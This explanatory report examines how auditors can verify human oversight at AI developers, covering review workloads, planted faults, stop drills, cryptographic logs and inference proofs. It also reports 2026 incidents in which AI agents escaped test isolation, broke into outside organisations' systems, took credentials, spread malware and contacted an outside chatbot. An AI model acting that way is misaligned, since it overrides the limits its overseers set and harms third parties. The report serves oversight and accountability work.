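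Appeals are even less useful for checking an AI developer's approvals. A patient who is wrongly denied coverage has a reason to appeal because they get a bill, but a team whose request is wrongly approved has no reason to complain. An auditor therefore has to reopen some approved cases and have another person decide them without seeing the original decision.

That person should preferably come from outside the company. One patient in ProPublica's report appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no documented history of vitamin D deficiency, which the test was meant to detect. An outside doctor eventually ruled that the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

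### Eighty-four seconds per case

Suppose four people at an AI developer review requests to give AI agents new permissions. Each works seven hours a day, and together they approve 1,200 requests a day. That gives them 84 seconds per request (4 × 7 × 3,600 ÷ 1,200), and less after breaks and meetings.

This does not prove whether the reviews are meaningful. If 1,100 of the requests are routine and take 20 seconds each, the reviewers have about 13 minutes for each of the other 100. But they might not use that time, since they could approve every request in a morning.

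The figure is more useful if the auditor knows how long a careful review takes. The auditor could measure this by asking several qualified people to read everything the procedure requires, without time pressure. If they need an average of 20 minutes, 1,200 requests would take 400 hours, and the company would need 58 reviewers instead of four. Four reviewers could not follow the procedure in the time available, however conscientious they were.

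AI increases this pressure by producing more work to check. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms, in which AI agents significantly increased how much code developers produced but not how much software the firms shipped. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) identifies review as the next bottleneck. A queue for review is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that reviewers are taking some time over their work. An auditor should worry more about a company whose AI produces three times as much code as last year while the number of reviewers and the length of the queue stay the same.

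### Reviewers who defer to AI

Even reviewers with enough time may not catch an AI system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people often cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that the oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

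In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Software engineers might do better or worse than radiologists, but the result is a good reason not to assume that hiring senior reviewers will stop wrong suggestions from being accepted.

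Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a concern for AI developers, who increasingly ask staff to check systems that outperform them. But a company may want human reviewers mainly to catch rare, serious failures, and they could be worth having for that even if they slightly reduce average accuracy.

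### Planting faulty cases

An auditor can measure how often reviewers catch faults by planting some among the real requests. Suppose the auditor submits 40 requests that the procedure says reviewers should refuse, for instance because a required test result is missing, and the reviewers refuse 34. The catch rate *p* is 34/40, or 85%. With so few cases, luck could have raised or lowered the result considerably. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the true rate:

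(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the range is about 71% to 93%. With 160 planted cases and the same share caught, the range would narrow to about 79% to 90%.

If 12 of the 1,200 real requests each day are faulty, reviewers who catch 85% of them would approve nine faulty requests in a five-day week. They would approve about four at the high end of the range for the catch rate and about 17 at the low end.

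However, the test does not prove that reviewers catch real faults as often as planted ones. The auditor can only plant faults that somebody has thought of, and reviewers may take more care if they suspect a test. People also miss more when there is less to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An auditor who plants all 40 cases on one day could make the reviewers look better than they usually are. Planting one a day for 40 working days would be fairer.

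The auditor also has to check how reviewers handled the sound requests, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 40 planted cases. The reasons for refusal matter too. If ten of the 34 refusals were over an unrelated formality, reviewers found the actual fault in only 24 of the 40 cases, or 60%.

To run such a test safely, the company should set its access system to block every planted request, even if a reviewer approves it, and let only one or two employees know which requests are fake. Managers can tell staff that tests take place without telling them when. They should not punish individuals for approving a fake request, or reviewers will start refusing sound requests to protect themselves.

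In a related test, mainly of software, a METR researcher took the place of an AI model to probe Anthropic's monitoring. To test human review, the auditor would also follow each alert to the person who received it and record what they did. If AI drafts the reviews, the auditor can plant the mistake in the draft, which would repeat the mammogram experiment with the company's own staff.

### Anthropic's staff and their AI assistants

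Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The share is roughly 90% for the team that makes Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. An outsider trying to verify human oversight would want to know how many of those rounds a person read.

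Anthropic uses several checks, which need different tests. Its February risk report covered monitoring of proposed code changes, automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, and the informal monitoring that happens as employees work. By April, Anthropic also listed AI-assisted code review among its blocking measures, which can stop something before it takes effect. An auditor could test the code review by submitting a faulty change and seeing whether anyone merges it. The monitoring of Claude Code is "offline", meaning it examines activity afterwards, so the auditor could plant a suspicious session and measure how long a person takes to follow up. Informal monitoring is the hardest to test. The auditor could ask employees for past cases in which they noticed something, then look for the messages they sent at the time.

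Planted messages could also expose gaps in coverage, such as the eleven months when Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its contractors' chats. The company had not noticed that gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If staff had tested every route into the model each week with a harmless message designed to set off the filters, they would probably have found the gap within days.

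Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether anyone was assigned to do the review. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments involved in its security incidents and "who, if anyone," was responsible for reviewing them. They had raised the matter on August 10 and wrote that Anthropic's reply had not addressed it. A company with a working review should be able to name the person or role responsible.

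The main public evidence about reviews before internal deployment comes from Anthropic's risk reports, each of which looks back at recent decisions. The company judges those decisions with hindsight, so its conclusion may be right even if the original review was hasty. To assess the original review, an outsider would need to know which test results the reviewers had read by the time staff got the model, how long they had to read them, and whether they had ever delayed a model.

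Anthropic also had an AI system review the August report. According to The Next Web, the company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model began its review by disclosing its conflict of interest and finished in 24 minutes. A person would have had to read nearly eight pages a minute just to finish the 186-page published report in that time.

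The model's review could still be useful, although it was not human oversight. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring, assuming the company was not silently leaving out the worst. A model that can search internal messages is better placed to test that assumption than any reader of the public version. However, Anthropic trained the model and decided what it could open. An outsider could test this kind of review by deleting a known incident from a copy of the draft and seeing whether the model reports the omission.

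### Google DeepMind's 88%

Google DeepMind has reported that about 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company used evidence like this to assess how far AI had automated its research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that AI is automating some parts of the work "but humans remain involved". The figure may be good evidence for that conclusion, but it was not designed to measure the quality of human review.

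"Steer or contribute" could cover both an engineer who rewrote half the code and one who typed a single instruction and accepted the result. The remaining 12% might include changes a person read closely before approving, or changes nobody saw. An outsider would therefore need separate counts of the changes a person requested, edited, read and approved.

To check the figure, an auditor could define those categories, draw 400 code changes at random and have two people classify each one from the logs. If 352 of the 400 fitted Google DeepMind's definition, the estimate would be 88%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The auditor could then plant faulty changes and record what share of them the people involved catch. That share would be a better measure of oversight than the 88%, which could fall simply because the company had automated some harmless chores.

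### Timing an emergency stop

OpenAI's promise to cut off a research model within 35 seconds is easier to test because it specifies a time, but an outsider first has to establish when the 35 seconds begin. OpenAI's *Control Room* counts from "a decision to intervene", while 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts from when the Control Room receives the order. If an engineer decides to stop a job and then takes four minutes to find it and send the order, OpenAI could meet the limit as 凤凰网 describes it but miss it by its own wording.

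Each time a research job asks a model for more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. After the Control Room marks the job as stopped, the software refuses these requests, but with a delay. 凤凰网 explains that the delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions that can be slightly out of date, and that OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop.

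In a technical drill, the auditor would choose jobs at random from a complete list, issue a stop order for each and record the time of its last output. A single delay of 50 seconds would disprove the claimed maximum. If all 59 of 59 jobs stopped in time, the auditor could rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, though this would not prove that the maximum always holds. The auditor should also switch off the Control Room under controlled conditions to check that output stops. Interrupting real training is expensive, so the company could supply dummy jobs for this part of the test, provided they connect to the system in the same way.

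The result would apply only to the jobs on that list. In November the Control Room covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate emergency arrangements for its customer-facing services, so a successful drill would not show how quickly it could shut down ChatGPT.

A drill should also include the people who decide to stop a job. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown failed when the agent in training contacted an outside chatbot in September, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it manually.

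To test the whole process, the auditor would plant alerts when the staff on call did not expect them, such as early on a Sunday morning. For each alert, the auditor would note when somebody acknowledged it, opened the record, made a decision and sent the order, and when the output stopped. The auditor could then compare these times with OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Some of the planted alerts should be false alarms, so that staff cannot pass the test by stopping everything.

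The auditor should also note whether a person made the decision. OpenAI expects AI models to "soon drive most security work", and in a future drill, software might do everything. That could be safer than waiting for an engineer to respond, but the company could not count the stop as human oversight.

Staff may also hesitate to stop a large training run because doing so wastes money and delays colleagues. A drill using a job they know is a dummy would not test for this hesitation, so at least some drills should use a job they believe is real.

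## Tamper-evident records and cryptographic proof

Most ways of checking human oversight rely on records that the developer keeps and can edit. If an approval form is dated June 2, the reviewer may have signed it that day, or a manager may have typed the date three weeks later. Cryptography can make it very hard to alter a record afterwards without outsiders noticing, though it cannot stop anyone from writing a false record.

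### Hashes and timestamps

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The SHA-256 method, for example, computes a 32-byte number from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same number, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of an approval while keeping the approval itself private. If an auditor later obtains the file, they can compute its hash and check whether it matches the published one.

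An outsider may be able to work out the contents of a very short record from its hash. If a file contains only the word "approved" or "refused", they can hash both words and see which result matches the file's hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

To prove that a record existed by a certain time, the developer sends its hash, but not the record itself, to an independent timestamping service. The service adds the date and time and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

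A signed timestamp proves that a record existed by the stated time, but not that the record is true or the only one. A developer could timestamp both an approval and a refusal on the same day, then show the auditor whichever one later suited it.

### A log built as a tree of hashes

An append-only log makes that trick riskier, because it keeps the hashes of all the records in order, and an auditor can ask to see the record behind any of them. The software combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process on the results until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes its hash, then the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root, so the root serves as a fingerprint of the whole log.

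Suppose the log holds 1,048,576 (2^20) review records, so the software reaches the root after 20 rounds of pairing. To show that one approval is in the log, the developer gives the auditor the record and the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels. The auditor hashes the record, joins the result to the first neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and repeats the last two steps at each level. If the final result matches the published root, the record is in the log.

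The proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the hashes would take about 34 million bytes. Doubling the size of the log would add only one hash to the proof. Nine hashes would be enough for the imaginary developer with 420 requests a year. The proof also reveals nothing about the contents of the other records.

The auditor can also check that the developer has only added records to the log. If the log has grown from 524,288 records to 1,048,576, the old root should now be the hash of the left half of the tree. The developer supplies the hash of the right half, and the auditor checks that the two hashes together produce the new root. Other sizes can take more hashes, but about 20 are enough for a log this big.

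None of this needs new research. Chrome and Safari already require the certificates that identify websites to appear in public logs of this kind, which helps people spot certificates issued to impostors.

### Catching a backdated approval

Suppose the developer publishes the root every Friday. On Wednesday, June 3, staff give employees access to a new model without the required review. On June 24, a manager notices the omission and writes an approval backdated to June 2.

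An approval from June 2 should be in the log by Friday, June 5. But the manager cannot add one to that part of the log later without changing that week's root, which outsiders have already saved. The manager can only add the approval to the end of the log, so the first root that includes it is the one from June 26. When the auditor asks for a proof that matches the June 5 root, the developer cannot produce one.

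Publishing a weekly root exposes altered records only if outsiders keep the old roots. A developer that held the only copies could change a record and rebuild the entire tree. It could also give the auditor one root and journalists another, so the people who hold the roots need to compare them. The developer could still backdate a record by up to a week, since an approval written on Thursday, June 4, but dated June 2 would be included in Friday's root. Publishing a root every hour would reduce that gap to an hour.

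Cryptographic proofs cannot reveal that a record was never entered. If the manager had written nothing, every proof would still be valid and every root would look normal. The auditor would have to detect the missing review from other records, such as account permissions.

The developer can make omissions harder by having the access system log each request automatically and block access to the model until the log returns a receipt. If somebody skips the review, the log contains a request with no decision, and nobody can remove that entry later.

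### Attesting to the model that is running

A reviewer's approval is worth little if employees or customers then get a different model. The approval should therefore include a hash of the model's weights. Outsiders also need evidence of which weights are running, and they usually have none. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that even an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves.

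Hardware attestation is one way to check which software a computer ran. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can then check that the expected software was running on a genuine chip.

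Companies already use cryptographic proof. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, gives Google's Private AI Compute as an example in production. Anthropic has published a design sketch with the security firm Pattern Labs.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues apply the idea to safety tests and build a prototype. The developer puts its model into the sealed area and the auditor puts in the test. The hardware runs the test on the model and signs a statement linking the result to both. The auditor never gets the model's weights, and the developer cannot train the model to pass the test because it never sees the questions.

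*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the method still depends on the hardware makers. The paper also cites BadRAM, an attack in which a tampered memory module misreports its size to bypass the processor's protection. Such attacks matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing because the developer being examined often has physical control of the machines.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

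In a cryptographic proof of inference, the developer publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights, then proves that those weights produced a given reply. Outsiders can check the proof without trusting a chip. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using such proofs to show that a private model achieved its stated benchmark scores.

The main obstacle to cryptographic proof was computing time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put it at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (February 2026) described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model.

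Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, on November 2. After the model replies, FlashProve repeats the calculation and commits to the intermediate numbers with trees of hashes. It also stores the numbers in an error-correcting code, which spreads the effect of any false step across much of the data, so a checker who looks at a few random points is almost certain to catch a mistake. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights.

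Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a rival system and compares the two. Both measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 times; 94 times at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
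| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | About 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No; about 19,000 proofs would reveal them |
| Status | Research prototype | Research software for open models |

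The overheads are not directly comparable because each team measured against different software for running the model. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to prepare a model, but that preparation covers roughly 16 million requests.

Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the results of ordinary calculations can vary slightly with how the computer groups its work. Solberg reports that Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the two versions disagree at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. A company that wants proofs that exactly match the model it serves would have to serve the whole-number version, which is slightly less accurate in Sable's case.

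FlashProve's one-token default is a bigger weakness for an auditor. Suppose a company always serves the most likely token but secretly answers 5% of requests with a cheaper model, which would choose the same token as the approved model 80% of the time. Each randomly chosen proof then has a 1% chance of exposing the substitution (5% × 20%). A sample of 59 requests would catch it 45% of the time, and the auditor would need 299 for a 95% chance. At FlashProve's speed, one graphics processor could prove that many in about 48 minutes, so a spot check is practical even though proving every reply is not. FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply instead, but by a looser standard.

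Another gap, according to Pogorelec, is that FlashProve's developers proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but do not promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Somebody has to compare the three by hand. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic itself calls the work "intermediate progress".

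Other researchers are trying to make proofs faster or more practical. Anchuri and colleagues record the model's calculation in a tree of hashes and reveal only randomly chosen paths through it, which takes much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to produce proofs for replies from commercial services without changing how those services run their models. In one test, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, so the method is far from able to cover a leading company's traffic.

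Anthropic suggests four uses for such proofs, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). One is that regulators could eventually enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. An officer would approve the commitment to a particular model, and customers could check that their replies came from that model. This would do more for public releases than for internal deployment, because nobody would ask for proofs from an unapproved model that only employees use.

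### Safety tests that outsiders can replay

*Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, an August 2026 proposal by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, combines several of these tools. Tang starts from the problem that outsiders reading a system card cannot confirm that the company tested the system they are using, or that the test transcript is complete. "Model 4.5" may change from one day to the next while keeping the same name. Tang thinks makers of operating systems handle this better because they can publish a hash for every component.

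Tang proposes three steps:

1. The developer includes an identity hash in the name of each model version it deploys, and runs the model in a way that always gives the same output for the same input.
2. It runs the system card's tests in a trusted execution environment, which records the complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. It places an identical copy of the system in escrow and commits in advance to when it will release it, for example once public models are already more capable in every risky area. Anyone can then rerun the tests and compare the results.

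Until the release, the developer could use proofs of inference to show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

The hardest part is probably setting the release date. A developer has commercial reasons to argue that public models have not caught up yet, so someone else should decide when they have. If catching up takes three years, the public will learn about a misleading test far too late to affect the decision to release the model. Still, a company that expects outsiders to replay its tests one day has a good reason to include the bad results.

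The hash also has to cover more than the model's weights. Anthropic's biological weapons filters are separate from the model, so a proof that Claude wrote each reply could have succeeded every time even while the filters were not running on the contractors' chats. Tang's comparison with operating systems suggests hashing every component, including filters, instructions and monitoring software. Outsiders would then need attestation that all of them were running.

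### What a reviewer's signature proves

A reviewer can sign an approval with a secret key. The signature proves that the key was used, whether by the reviewer, a colleague who borrowed their laptop, or an AI agent with permission to sign routine requests. A physical key that needs a fingerprint would rule out some of these possibilities, but the reviewer could still sign without opening the file.

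These tools can authenticate a record, a computation or a model, but they cannot show that a person read and understood what they approved. If Cigna's doctors had cryptographically signed every denial and entered it in a perfect log, the company would have had more than 300,000 valid signatures on claims that, according to former employees, nobody had read.

A tamper-evident log would at least have preserved the review times. If the access system records when a reviewer opens a file and when they decide, and outsiders hold the log's root hashes, nobody can later change a review time from 1.2 seconds to ten minutes without detection.

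## Evidence from employees and incidents

An auditor can check only what a company has recorded. Employees may know about things nobody wrote down, and an accident can reveal that a safeguard wasn't working when everyone assumed it was.

Incidents can also prompt a company to look for rare failures that routine sampling would probably miss. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 past test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. An auditor who checked 2,995 runs at random, enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, would have had only a 12% chance of picking any of the six. Anthropic searched all the runs because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar incident.

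Employees sometimes notice a problem well before their managers do. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an AI agent reach the internet and exchange messages with other agents, which OpenAI had not allowed. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the messages were, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI did not understand the problem until late July, but anyone on that team could have told an outsider about it in June.

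### Weighing an insider's account

Suppose a former employee of an AI developer tells a journalist that colleagues used a new model for a week before anyone reviewed it. The journalist should find out how the employee knows. Someone who used the model that week is a better witness than someone who only heard about it, but even they may not know whether a reviewer had approved it. An employee who ran the access system could know both that colleagues used the model and whether it had been approved.

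A second witness adds little if they heard the story from the first. An email announcing the model to staff would be better evidence, because the journalist could compare its date with the date of the approval. A company's refusal to show the approval does not confirm the story, since many companies refuse to discuss any internal decision.

An insider's motive affects how much checking their account needs, but not whether it is true. A person who has just lost their job may want revenge. Criticism from a current employee who owns shares is more credible, because they could lose money if people believe it. The company's denial deserves the same scrutiny, because the company also has something to lose.

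The journalist also needs the version of the rule that was in force in April. If that version covered only models available to the whole company, a small team may have broken no rule, even if the employee is right about every fact.

An insider's warning can attract wide public attention without revealing whether a developer follows its safety policy. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a resignation letter that received more than 100 million views and helped bring three senators together behind an AI safety bill. Coxon knew the work, having spent three years on the early training of models at Anthropic and OpenAI. But the warning was about where the technology was heading and was not evidence that Anthropic had broken its safety policy.

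### Anthropic's reporting policy

In November 2025 Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). By March 2026 Anthropic had published its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, including an update that added reporting channels.

The policy is written mainly for employees and board members. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, thinks it also covers research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. If so, an embedded evaluator who noticed a skipped review could report it just as an employee could. The policy deals only with suspected breaches of the safety framework. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published when AIWI wrote its analysis.

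At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer unless staff choose another executive or the complaint is about the officer. People can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system. The policy forbids retaliation, and Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it also protected people who reported outside the company.

The board gets its quarterly update on these reports, but outsiders cannot tell whether staff have reported ten breaches or none.

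### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers many more subjects than Anthropic's policy, but reports about safety get a less formal response.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Suspected breaches of the safety framework | Misconduct of any kind, and AI safety concerns |
| Who can report | Employees and directors, and apparently partners and evaluators | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for OpenAI |
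| Anonymous reports | Yes, through an outside system | Yes, through an "Integrity Line" |
| Response to a safety report | Investigation | Review by the compliance team and subject experts |
| What the board hears | A quarterly update on reports | Concerns that staff escalate to it |
| What the public hears | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed |

OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns, a category that includes noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework. When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

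An informal review makes sense when colleagues disagree about how dangerous a model is, since the disagreement may not involve a broken rule, but it is a weak response to a report that someone skipped a required approval. OpenAI treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so a manager who deliberately skipped the approval could face an investigation, while one who forgot might not. But the company often cannot know whether a breach was deliberate until it has investigated. It could avoid this problem by initially treating every report of a framework breach as possible misconduct.

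AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had given OpenAI feedback on the previous version, so it was partly judging how well OpenAI had followed its advice.

*Call on AI companies*, an appeal made before Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, lists Google DeepMind among the companies without a public one. It is unclear whether it has published one since. Without a public policy, outsiders cannot tell whether a Google DeepMind employee could report a skipped review to anyone except the managers involved.

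### Three dismissals at OpenAI

As of early October 2026, there was no clear public case in which a staff report had exposed a breach of a developer's published safety framework. Anthropic found its 2024 shortfalls through its own review. Staff may have been afraid to report breaches, or companies may have privately fixed the breaches that staff reported.

The closest recent case is OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they considered the stated reasons pretexts. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Balesni was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak had been the technical contact for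 METR and Redwood Research, which carried out an outside investigation. He says the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he communicated with METR. Wang says she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to disconnect it.

OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found that the AI safety researchers it fired violated its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

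Balesni and Korbak were well placed to know how the company dealt with outside investigators, but all three have reasons to dispute their dismissals, and OpenAI has reasons to defend them. METR declined to comment, and the memo gives only OpenAI's account. The findings of OpenAI's investigation and the logs showing what Wang opened and when would be better evidence.

Even if the researchers are right, their dismissals would not show that OpenAI breached its Preparedness Framework. They might show that it breached its ban on retaliation, but that is uncertain. The *Raising Concerns Policy* explicitly protects reports to outside authorities such as regulators and Congress, but METR is not such an authority, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

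### The incidents of 2026

Developers have published more about their accidents than about their staff's complaints. The table compares three disclosures.

| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, from April | OpenAI, September 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard that should have worked | Isolation from the internet during tests | Isolation from the internet during tests | Isolation during training, with monitoring as a backup |
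| What happened | Models broke into Hugging Face's systems | Models broke into three organisations' systems | An agent contacted a public chatbot |
| How the company found out | A security alert on July 19 | A search of old test runs on July 23 and 24 | An alarm within 15 minutes |
| Time from discovery to disclosure | Two days | Six days | Five days |
| What changed | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, central incident response | More monitoring of tests, stricter checks on testing partners | New blocks in two separate layers, a training pause |

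The time a company takes to disclose a problem depends heavily on the date it treats as the discovery. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27. Staff investigated and found that agents were communicating without permission, but OpenAI acknowledges that the on-call team advised there was no need to stop the test. A second alert followed on July 5. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

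The June 27 decision to let the test continue may be the most important fact in the report for anyone checking human oversight, because people made it after seeing the warning. But the 16-entry timeline in OpenAI's accompanying blog post omits it, with no entries between June 26 and July 4. A reader of an incident account should therefore look for the first warning as well as the official date of detection, and find out who decided what in between.

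It is unclear whether the on-call team broke a rule. OpenAI published its 30-minute rule on August 18, so outsiders cannot use it to judge a decision made in June. They would need the response procedure in force on June 27, the alert's priority and the information the team had. If the August rule had applied and the alert had top priority, staff should have paused the test, because they had established that the activity was real.

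The outside investigation does not resolve this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist. It is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators studied the behaviour of the agents rather than the staff, and they examined only events from June 26 to July 13, which excludes both the warning in May and OpenAI's response after July 19. Their report is therefore much better evidence about what the models did than about whether people followed procedure.

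Anthropic's three incidents happened because the company and its testing partner, Irregular, misunderstood each other about whether the test environment had internet access. Anthropic told Claude that there was no internet access, so the models mostly treated real companies as part of the exercise. One model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

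Anthropic calls its search proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but the search began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then, the earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped. To tell whether staff deviated from a written procedure or the procedure was inadequate, an outsider would need to know whether it required those checks. They would also need the exact date of the earliest incident, because Anthropic used three versions of its framework in April.

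A fourth case came to light in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms the total of four. *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems*, published by the anonymous website 0dev, dates the newly disclosed incident to a test in January. If that date is right, version 2.2 of the framework applied at the time, and the public learned of the incident about eight months later. The July search either did not cover that test or missed the break-in. Outsiders should find out which, because a search that missed one break-in may have missed others.

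According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), Anthropic responded to the incidents by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. It also planned an independent review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

Mascellino reports that Meta also disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Containment failed, but outsiders do not know which review should have prevented this, how Meta noticed, or how long it took to tell anyone. Until those facts are public, the incident is of little use for judging Meta's oversight.

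### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI had a written safety case for the training run that went wrong on September 20. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the monitoring worked. An incident like this can show that an approved safety case was wrong even if everyone followed the approval procedure.

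OpenAI disclosed the incident on Friday, September 25, within the six-business-day limit it had set itself on September 16 for straightforward cases. According to 北京商报, the company also abandoned the affected run, even though the training already penalised this kind of escape.

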